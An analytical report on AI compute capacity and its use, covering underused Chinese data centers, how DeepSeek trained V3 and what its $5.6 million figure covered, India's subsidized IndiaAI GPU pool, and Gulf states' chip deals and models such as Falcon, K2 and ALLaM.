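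Many data centers are far from the demand for computing. Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI compute but only about 11% of the demand, according to Guo, while the east has 55.9% of the compute and 74% of the demand. Signals from some western centers take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for coordinating self-driving cars. The delay matters much less for training, or for a task that takes an AI agent an hour. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap electricity, has attracted several of China's largest technology companies, partly because it is close to Beijing. Its existing and planned data centers total about 12.5 gigawatts, according to Huxiu.

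Speculation made the surplus worse. Local governments paid construction subsidies and handed out vouchers for compute, which drew in investors who knew little about the industry. Chen's sources described some who wanted the cheap land, loans or subsidized electricity that came with a data center more than they wanted customers, and such investors had little reason to care how the chips were used.

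In UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*, Wang Yue, who heads a CAICT department that studies computing centers, says that the same hardware yields clearly different amounts of effective compute depending on how well its operators run it. The differences come from how well they divide jobs across chips, manage traffic between them, recover from failures and share the cluster among users. Meta's engineers did much the same work for Llama 3. Guancha claims that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips can do less than a well-tuned one of 200.

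Owners also lacked commercial skill. Guo says many still behave like property developers, putting up a building and then waiting for tenants. Customers want someone to tune their jobs and deal with failures, and increasingly they want to pay for a finished result without managing the machines.

A few small local centers did much better. In Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, the AI center installed DeepSeek's models in February 2025 alongside an existing model from the Chinese company iFlytek, and offered both to local schools, hospitals, tourism businesses and government offices. CAICT reports that the center was more than 80% full within three months. A center in Ningbo, on the east coast, has kept its use above 80% since it opened in January 2023. CAICT picked these centers as good examples and doesn't explain how they measured their use. Still, Lichuan found customers without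 training a model of its own.

Weak demand and poor choices of chip and site probably left more chips idle than lack of skill did, but lack of skill was probably the main reason that the chips in use ran slowly. In Zhang's formula, idle chips and slow chips cause similar losses, so a center that fixed only its engineering would go from 30% to 50%.

### Shortage and surplus in 2026

Demand for computing power eventually grew. China's AI services processed about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to Huxiu. The market for rented compute grew 62% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, a Tencent executive said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no GPUs in the company's cloud were idle.

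This rise in demand did not fill the idle centers. Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, still estimated average use at about 30% in 2026. Customers wanted fast chips with mature software. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes unused lower-end capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. According to Guo, the best centers with around 1,000 GPUs use 60% to 85% of their capacity, while most centers of that size that are in western China or state-owned use 25% to 45%.

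Clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs have filled over 70% of their racks, but their server utilization is only 25% to 40%. Some customers evidently reserve more chips than they can keep in use.

Sixth Tone's commentary compares the idle centers to the fiber-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s. Most of that fiber went unused for years but later carried traffic for Google and Netflix. The comparison is too hopeful for many of the chips, because glass fiber lasts for decades, while a new generation of AI chips now comes out about every 12 months. Nvidia's best chips are an exception in China, where some resell for 70% of their original price after five years. Export controls are probably part of the reason, because they make these chips hard to replace.

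Some of the newer centers are empty for a different reason: they have power but can't get chips. According to Huxiu, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips on its most advanced line in 2026, while demand for Chinese-made AI chips is at least 4.2 million. Goldman Sachs found in July that tenants were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because both imported and Chinese chips were scarce, according to UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. Microsoft had the opposite problem, with chips but no powered building to put them in.

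Claims about the size of the shortage warrant caution. Guo calculates a gap of about 17% by comparing China's AI compute in June 2026 with a demand of 2,576.5 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). But Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives the same number as a forecast of China's total compute in 2026. The gap is then just the growth expected during the year.

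China's planning agency has tightened approvals for large new centers and is connecting existing ones into a national network so that customers can find spare capacity. The network helps centers that are poorly located or poorly marketed. It does less for those with unpopular chips, because jobs that run across different brands of chip lose much of their efficiency. Construction has continued despite the tighter approvals. In July the city of Qingyang in Gansu broke ground on a 5.1-billion-yuan center designed for 100,000 chips.

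The waste in China's data centers is concentrated among owners who had neither good chips nor a use for them. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity and called it a lazy assumption that China's data centers are empty. ByteDance alone rents about a fifth of that capacity.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

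DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted exports in October 2022. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 for the calculations used in training, but it exchanges data with neighboring chips at less than half the rate. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or just under 57 days on that cluster.

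Most of the saving came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters divided among many experts, but it uses only 37 billion of those parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much, though it would probably have been somewhat better.

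A sparse model like this is hard to train efficiently. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty that made the model slightly worse, but DeepSeek balanced the load without it. Tokens also have to travel between machines to reach their experts, which is slow on H800s. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how the engineers arranged the work so that the GPUs calculated one batch while the data for another was in transit. They also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the data to move.

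*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists two more techniques. Multi-head latent attention compresses the model's record of earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory when the finished model answers requests. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict tokens beyond the next one, so it learns more from each piece of text.

The largest Llama 3 model is a good comparison for DeepSeek-V3, because Meta released it five months earlier and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates its performance as similar to V3's or worse.

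| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | Up to 16,384 H100s |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Useful arithmetic per GPU-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

DeepSeek used about an eleventh of Meta's GPU-hours and a similarly small fraction of its arithmetic, so each GPU did about the same amount of useful work per hour at both companies. DeepSeek's much-praised engineering let it match Meta's rate even though its model needs a lot of communication between chips and its chips are bad at it. Almost all of the elevenfold reduction in GPU-hours came from the training recipe, which required less arithmetic.

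DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible, despite doubts about whether it reported them honestly. To do 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.788 million GPU-hours, its chips had to run at about 33% of their ordinary 16-bit peak, which good teams routinely reach. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek staff, argues that designing software and hardware use together can help smaller teams compete with larger ones. V3 supports this for teams as good as DeepSeek's, but finding out how rare such teams are would require comparing many developers.

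### What $5.6 million paid for

Soon after R1 appeared, many commentators wrote that DeepSeek had built a leading model for $5.6 million. That figure is V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours of training multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek stated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data.

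Those experiments probably cost several times more than V3's final run. If that run took about the same share of research and development compute as the final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, the total compute cost was between $25 million and $45 million. That excludes the salaries of a team that had already trained V2 and tested much of V3's design on it.

DeepSeek also owned its chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 GPUs would cost about $61 million, not counting networking or buildings, and the company had many more. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the export controls began. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100 and H800 generation, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and the estimate includes chips DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer.

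A buyer who budgeted $5.6 million for a model like V3 would therefore have budgeted far too little. That is about what an equally skilled team would have paid to repeat the run once all the decisions had been made. The 2.4 billion GPU-hours that CAICT counted as unused in China equal about 860 runs of V3. Nobody could have used them this way, because most were on slower chips scattered across small centers, but the total amount of hardware was clearly not what separated the owners of these chips from DeepSeek.

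### Skill without enough chips

DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The United States had banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had used less training compute. The company planned to fix this with more pre-training.

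DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Its training compute works out to a little under 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times V3's but less than a tenth of what Grok 3 had used more than a year earlier. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests it could serve with this version, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's new Ascend systems shipped in volume.

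These are a company's explanations of its own weaknesses, and it has a reason to blame its chips rather than its research. But independent figures also suggest that Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones. At the end of 2025, the United States had 68.9% of the world's computing power and China had 14.5%, according to Guo. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies outspent China's four biggest by about eight to one on AI infrastructure. It adds that Chinese companies may also use state-backed centers, so their own spending may understate the computing power available to them.

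China's idle data centers were of little use to DeepSeek, because a skilled team can't easily make up for bad chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but never completed a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. A county government using a lesser brand had little chance of success, since one of China's best teams had failed with the country's best chips.

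Training on Chinese chips is possible, however. China Telecom has trained a model with a trillion parameters on 10,000 of them, according to CAICT, which gives no test scores for it. According to UDN, Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese chips do 10% to 30% as much computation per watt as imported ones, and that each unit of compute costs two to four times as much to install.

Other Chinese developers rent foreign chips that stay abroad, and their engineers in China use them over the internet. Export rules had not prohibited this as of September 2026, according to Huxiu. Investors have put $49 billion into data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, and a third of that money is Chinese. In July an American official accused Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of distilling Anthropic's models. Huxiu calls the distillation claim ambiguous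 but describes the use of foreign compute as an open secret in the industry.

Export controls have therefore made compute scarcer and more expensive for skilled Chinese developers without cutting them off. Their continued access makes it harder to tell how much of their success comes from skill, because a model that seems to have been built with few chips may have relied partly on a cluster in Malaysia.

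### The gap between open-weight and closed models

China's leading open-weight models roughly show what skilled teams can do with less compute. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in October 2026, the best open-weight model scored 46, which was 12 points below the top model overall.

Some of the 12 points may reflect the shortage of compute, because the index gives heavy weight to long tasks that use tools, and a model has to attempt a great many of these in training to become good at them. The weakness could equally come from having less private data on how people work. An open-weight developer may also have a better model that it hasn't released. China also has closed models, such as ByteDance's, so the gap doesn't measure a difference between countries.

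Meta could buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as it could afford, yet its Muse Wonder scored two points below the best open-weight model. Anthropic, which has both the skill and the chips, then released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. This widened the gap with open-weight models to 19 points, unless a better one had appeared by then.

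## India: a subsidized pool of GPUs and its low use

India's national AI program has also struggled to find users for the GPUs it subsidizes, but it has put much less public money at risk than China's local governments did. The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, or about $1.1 billion (a crore is 10 million). Private companies buy most of the GPUs, and the government pays part of the bill when an approved user rents one.

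### How the pool works

Compute gets ₹4,563 crore, or 44% of the budget, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Building large models and financing start-ups each get a little under ₹2,000 crore, training people gets ₹883 crore and datasets get ₹200 crore.

Cloud companies that want to join the pool bid a price per GPU-hour for each type of chip, and the lowest bid becomes the reference price. These prices averaged about ₹115 after the early rounds. The government pays up to 40%, according to a record from the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament. At the full subsidy, users pay about ₹69, close to the ₹65 that officials usually quote. For an H100, they pay more, ₹92 an hour, or about a dollar, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

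Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, students and government bodies apply through the IndiaAI Compute Portal. Akshita Singh (2026) reports in *India's AI compute race* that officials consider the applicant's eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, and that large requests receive additional review.

### Onboarded GPUs and GPUs in use

Officials describe the pool by the number of GPUs "onboarded", meaning that a provider has committed to supply them but may not have installed them yet. The official count was 38,231 in March 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), and more than 45,000 by June, according to Financial Express. In mid-2025, when the count was about 34,000, providers had installed only a little over 17,000, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

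Rajan Anandan, who runs the investment firm Peak XV, said in NDTV's *Affordablity Is Key To AI Success In India* (2026) that India had fewer than 10,000 active GPUs at the end of 2025, and that the number had since risen tenfold. His figures are rough estimates, but the Mission alone had onboarded more than 38,000 GPUs by that December, so if he is even roughly right, most of them were inactive.

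The widely repeated claim that less than a quarter of the pool was in use seems to come from one letter, which IndiaAI, the body that runs the Mission, sent to its providers. The Economic Times cited the letter in an article that put use at a fifth. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) carried the article's opening in March, and The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn't* attributes the article to the newspaper. According to the blog veda.ng, which relays the newspaper's figures, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which 12,638 (38%) had been assigned to users and 7,418 (22%) were in use. The ministry had not published the figures itself by August.

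The research firm Rhodium Group concluded in its October 2026 report, *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, that India is building compute faster than it can use it. The firm reported that nearly 80% of the Mission's GPUs were unused. That is close enough to the letter's 78% that it may be the same figure, in which case it was already at least seven months old.

About four fifths of the 25,681 unused GPUs in the letter had no assigned user, so bad engineering by users can't explain why those were idle. Some may not have been installed, in which case more than 22% of the working chips were in use. The letter also has no figures on how much useful arithmetic the 7,418 running GPUs did, so the pool's model FLOPs utilization is unknown.

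### What 9.3 million GPU-hours means

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, used a different measure in a written reply to parliament in July 2026. He said the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission* by the news agency ANI (2026). A junior minister repeated both numbers in August, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

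This is about 245 hours, or ten days, for each of the 38,000 GPUs. It is a little over three times the GPU time DeepSeek needed to train V3 once. In March 2025, though, the government said its first 18,693 GPUs were nearly nine times as many as DeepSeek had, according to PIB, its press office. The average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-GPU server for about seven months.

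But the figure of 9.3 million GPU-hours almost certainly leaves out the largest awards. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that the government chose in April 2025 to build a large Indian language model, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 17.9 million GPU-hours. IndiaAI's portal also lists total subsidies of about ₹1,326 crore, far more than 9.3 million GPU-hours could cost.

| | GPU-hours | Time on 38,000 GPUs |
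|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned for 237 projects | 9.3 million | 10 days |
| Reported award to Sarvam | 17.9 million | 20 days |
| All subsidies on the portal, if they paid the full price of H100s | 87 million | 95 days |

The last row uses the lowest H100 bid from May 2025, ₹153 an hour. If the government paid only 40% of the price, the same subsidies would support about 217 million GPU-hours, or 238 days. These are hours awarded, and users may not have used them all. Still, ten days is clearly too low. The 7,418 GPUs in the letter would have used up 9.3 million hours in less than eight weeks.

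### Why so many chips had no users

Administration was slow. The article on telecomlive blamed the low use on long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* reports that a parliamentary committee complained of delays in procuring the 10,000 GPUs the Mission had originally promised. Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* reports that two providers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, were late installing their GPUs, and that founders ran into eligibility rules and uncertain renewals. These delays could explain many of the unassigned chips in March, but they are a weaker explanation for October, when a senior official was still complaining of too little demand.

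Users also need cash, because the subsidy usually covers less than half the bill. Sarvam's six months of compute cost about ₹247 crore, and the government reportedly covered ₹99 crore in return for debt that may convert into a 1% to 2% stake. The remaining ₹148 crore, about $16 million, is a lot for an Indian start-up. According to Rhodium Group, India's AI start-ups together raised $1.3 billion in the previous year.

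Government spending was also slow. IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore by February 2026, less than 4% of its five-year budget. The amount received was about a fifth of what one Chinese county, Dong'e, planned to spend on its data center. Late payments may have kept chips idle, but low use would also have kept spending down, because the government pays when someone uses a GPU.

The rental terms don't suit training well. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting a model to their own data. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the chips suit inference better than training a frontier model. His point seems less true of the first bidding round, in which H100s and H200s made up 14,376 of the 18,693 GPUs. But a large training run needs its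 chips connected in one place, and in mid-2025 the pool's 34,381 GPUs were divided among 14 providers, an average of fewer than 2,500 each. Once Sarvam had its 4,096 GPUs, there can't have been many large clusters left.

Few Indian companies want a cluster that big. Kate estimates that about 60% of demand comes from start-ups running chatbots and similar services, and another quarter from companies fine-tuning existing models. Kanishk Agrawal, the technology chief of an IT company, said that training a language model from scratch was impractical for many start-ups because it takes so much computing power and good data. These start-ups can build on a foreign model instead.

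Even companies that need GPUs may not want the Mission's. Start-ups often get free credits for Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud with their venture funding, according to The Ken, so the Mission's subsidized GPUs compete with free computing power. According to Rhodium Group, India's big IT companies prefer global clouds because they must meet many countries' rules, and they mostly deploy AI services rather than build models.

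Officials and politicians dispute that India lacks skilled people. Raghav Chadha, an opposition member of parliament, argued in February 2026 that the bottleneck was GPUs, not talent or money, according to *GPU Shortage, Not Funds, Chokes India's AI Dreams*. IndiaAI's chief executive cited a deep pool of AI talent, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100000*. India has about 6 million IT workers, but few have designed new architectures or prepared training data, and Subbarao sees a shortage of researchers who can do this work.

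The government received more than 500 proposals from model builders and chose 12 in the first two phases, according to PIB. It had identified 20 by July 2026. It is unclear whether few applicants were good enough or the government wanted to fund only a few.

The shortage of skill probably reduced use of the pool mainly by limiting demand for GPUs. Ten teams training at Sarvam's scale would have needed 40,960 GPUs, more than the whole pool had in March 2026. India doesn't seem to have had ten teams with both the skill and the money to train at that scale. Faster approvals and longer leases would have helped existing teams, but probably wouldn't have brought all the GPUs into use.

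### Selling capacity abroad during a shortage

In October 2026 the government was preparing to encourage providers to rent their GPUs to customers worldwide at commercial prices, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Providers had asked for this so they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. A senior official said, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

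Two weeks later, *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reported the opposite complaint from companies. Investors and founders described waiting three to four months for GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said the company didn't have enough GPUs and that suppliers had promised more in three to six months.

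Both complaints can be true. The robotics company CynLr was waiting for cards to put in its own machines, which a cloud pool can't supply. Juspay runs about 95% of its AI-assisted coding on open models and needs GPUs continuously, so a short lease is of little use to it. Others wanted to reserve capacity for years. Demand had also grown since the March letter. Indian customers evidently wanted particular chips on particular terms, much as customers in China did, and the number of GPUs in the pool is a poor measure of whether they could get them.

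Foreign sales would help providers more than Indian developers, because a provider that can charge full price abroad has little reason to reserve good chips for subsidized users at home. The government's other change partly guards against this. In the latest round, for 10,000 GPUs, it plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it to applicants. This secures the chips for Indian users, but taxpayers will now bear the loss if the chips sit idle.

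### What the pool has produced

Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the larger of which is close to the 120 billion the government had selected it to build. Sarvam built them quickly. Its provider, Yotta, was due to deliver the last of the 4,096 GPUs in July 2025, and the government presented the models at a summit in New Delhi the following February. The other products include a speech model from Gnani, a video generator from Avataar, and multilingual models from BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay.

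In late 2026 the ministry unveiled EKA-1, a model for mathematics, coding and reasoning made by Soket AI. It has 26 billion parameters, was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens and supports more than 100 human and programming languages. If it uses all its parameters for each token, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as Arcee's Trinity Large. At the efficiency good teams get from H100s, that is about a million GPU-hours, or roughly a day on 38,000 of them. The ministry released two smaller models at the same time, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, which ZenteiQ trained on Google's AI chips.

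By the same calculation, Sarvam's award could have supported about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. It isn't clear how much of this computing power went into the two released models.

The quality of the models is also unclear. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports official claims that some of them beat leading frontier models on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. This is plausible because foreign developers have less reason to optimize for Indian languages, and the Artificial Analysis index would mostly miss such a strength. But the claims come from the government, which paid for the models, and EKA-1 does not appear to have an independent score yet.

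### Whether access to chips builds skill

Defenders of the Mission can accept that India has few experienced teams and still argue for cheap GPUs, because people learn to train models by training them, which they can't do without chips. The government makes a version of this argument when it says that limited access to compute used to confine AI development to a few large institutions. On this view, low use in the first two years is a poor measure of success, because the program is meant to train the people who will use the chips later.

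Hugging Face's experience supports the claim that people learn by training models. The Mission's average grant, enough for one eight-GPU server, also looks suitable, since about half the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than that.

It is less certain that the grants reach people who will learn to train models. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government entities and only 27 to academic institutions and researchers, according to IANS. A ministry that runs a chatbot on subsidized GPUs learns something about AI, but not how to recover from a loss spike during training. The Mission has also awarded 686 fellowships and approved 543 training laboratories, mostly in smaller cities. These laboratories teach data annotation, data curation and applied data science, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and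 innovation*. These skills are useful, but very different from those needed to run a large cluster.

India also has to keep the people it trains. Vaishnaw has claimed that the Mission is bringing skilled people home in a "reverse brain drain", according to Digital Terminal's *IndiaAI Mission Marks Milestone as National Compute Capacity Surpasses 34,000 GPUs*. But the best of them could earn far more at an American AI developer.

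To build skill, the government has to decide how widely to spread its chips. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY wants the chips concentrated on a few strong groups, because scale matters so much for frontier models. Subbarao would give researchers in safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with very little paperwork, and give start-ups more compute as they show results. Balaji's approach would probably produce a better model sooner, while Subbarao's would give more people practice. Most of the pool was unassigned in March, so the government could have done a good deal of both.

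A more basic objection is that chips are the wrong thing to subsidize. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that compute gets cheaper without Indian help, while nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. The Mission spends about 23 times as much on compute as on datasets. Patel and Han's experiments give Sahdev's argument some support, since better data saved more compute than better model design did. Subbarao made the same point about Indian languages when he said that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little text to train on. Most of the work of collecting and cleaning that text doesn't need a GPU, and it would also give Indian engineers practice in one of the skills they are said to lack.

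## The Gulf states: chips, foreign partners and local models

Unlike India, which divided a modest budget among many small users, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are spending far more through a few organizations. They have few experienced AI researchers of their own. The ruling families of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar control about $3.5 trillion of state wealth, according to *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026), a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS. The UAE's main AI company is G42, which the country's national security adviser controls. Saudi Arabia's is Humain. The state's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of Humain, and the oil company Aramco bought the rest in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

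### Chips planned, licensed and running

Announcements from the Gulf often mix long-term targets, American export licenses and working machines, which are very different quantities.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 5 gigawatts of data centers, up to 500,000 advanced chips a year | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 |
| Licensed | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; approved buyers have needed no license since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 |
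| Running in late 2026 | First chips delivered by May, but no confirmation that the first 200 megawatts are open | Nvidia and AMD systems serving customers, size unclear |

The UAE's largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, whose first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. Under the May 2025 plan, OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE, G42 pays for it, and the first 200 megawatts open by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. The United States also agreed to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year.

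The first licenses were much smaller. The US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on strict security and reporting conditions (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The approval came on November 19, 2025 (Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, 2026), and the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first delivery almost six months later (Khaleej Times, *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official*, 2026).

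In July 2026 the United States dropped the license requirement for the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American companies. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027 to become American companies. If they don't, they have to apply for approval again. No other Middle Eastern state has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so Saudi Arabia's Humain still depends on licenses.

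It is unclear how much of Stargate UAE is operating. An executive at a state AI company said construction "never stopped" during the war with Iran and the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. In late October, The National still expected that capacity to open in 2026 but could not tell how far the work had got (*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and Iran later named Stargate as a possible target.

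Officials will now probably spread the rest of the campus over several sites, some underground, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That would protect the chips but make them harder to use in one training run, as SpaceX found when it tried to link sites ten miles apart.

Humain has also ordered far fewer chips than it plans to acquire. In November 2025 it announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years. Its expanded agreement of October 2026 covers about 27,000, of which only about 6,000 start arriving in 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Even with the first order of 18,000, reported in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), the total is less than 8% of the 600,000.

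By early September, Humain had an Nvidia cloud running government and business jobs (TelecomTV, *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*) and a working system of AMD chips (Evertiq, *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia*, 2026). At its larger sites, builders have started on the first 100 megawatts of a campus on the Red Sea coast (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026), but in October Humain was still seeking a contractor for another 100 megawatts in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). Its target of 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 therefore looks very optimistic.

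Either company's first license would still cover enough chips for a large training run. A GB300 has a peak of at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at ordinary training precision. At an MFU of 40%, 35,000 of them would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the training compute of Grok 3, in about five weeks. At the 10% assumed for an inexperienced team, they would take a little over four months. Gulf developers have not published a training run close to that size.

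### Falcon, K2 and the Arabic models

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center in Abu Dhabi, built a strong model well before the current construction began. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes Falcon 180B, which TII trained from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. TII rented the chips from Amazon's cloud and wrote its own training software to cope with the limited connections between them.

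Training Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens). The team used 19 tokens per parameter, almost exactly what the Chinchilla rule recommends. TII ranked the model among the three best in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large, but it scored about 70% on the MMLU exam, well behind GPT-4's 86%. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used more than five times as much compute. But compute was not the only limit, because about fifteen months later DeepSeek trained V3, a much stronger model, with slightly less compute than Falcon 180B.

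TII then concentrated on smaller models. Its Falcon 3 family, from December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters. The largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. TII compared it with open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters and did not claim that it matched frontier models. The compute used in TII's largest training runs had therefore not grown in almost two years, while xAI had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

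The best-known recent model from the UAE is K2 Think, which G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released in September 2025. They built it on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added their own post-training and a system that plans each answer and picks the best of several attempts. When people use the model, it runs on chips from the American company Cerebras, which keep the whole model in fast on-chip memory (*K2-Think*, 2025). Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the base model, so a free download gave the team the benefit of almost as much pre-training compute as TII had used for Falcon 180B.

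The K2 Think team reported scores in competition mathematics that matched those of much larger open-weight models. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems were also in the training data, and that K2 Think was given several attempts at each problem and help from a second model, while the other models were scored on a single unaided attempt. The reported scores are therefore weak evidence that MBZUAI had caught up with other developers.

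MBZUAI trained its next model, K2-V2, from scratch. The model dates from December 2025 and has 70 billion parameters. Its training used 12 trillion tokens and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that, after simple fine-tuning, the model was comparable to larger Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3.1. Artificial Analysis gave it 46 on its index at the time, when the leading model had 73. MBZUAI can clearly train a sound model, and it publishes more about its methods than almost anyone, but K2-V2 was far from the frontier.

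Building Arabic models is a more modest goal. G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras trained the first Jais model in 2023 on a Cerebras machine in California. Saudi Arabia's data authority built most of its first ALLaM models by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic and English text. Humain took over that work and released ALLaM 34B in August 2025. It said it had built the model from scratch and described it as the most advanced built in the Arab world, which is a much easier standard to meet than matching the world's best models. Such a model may still handle local dialects and institutions better than a foreign one.

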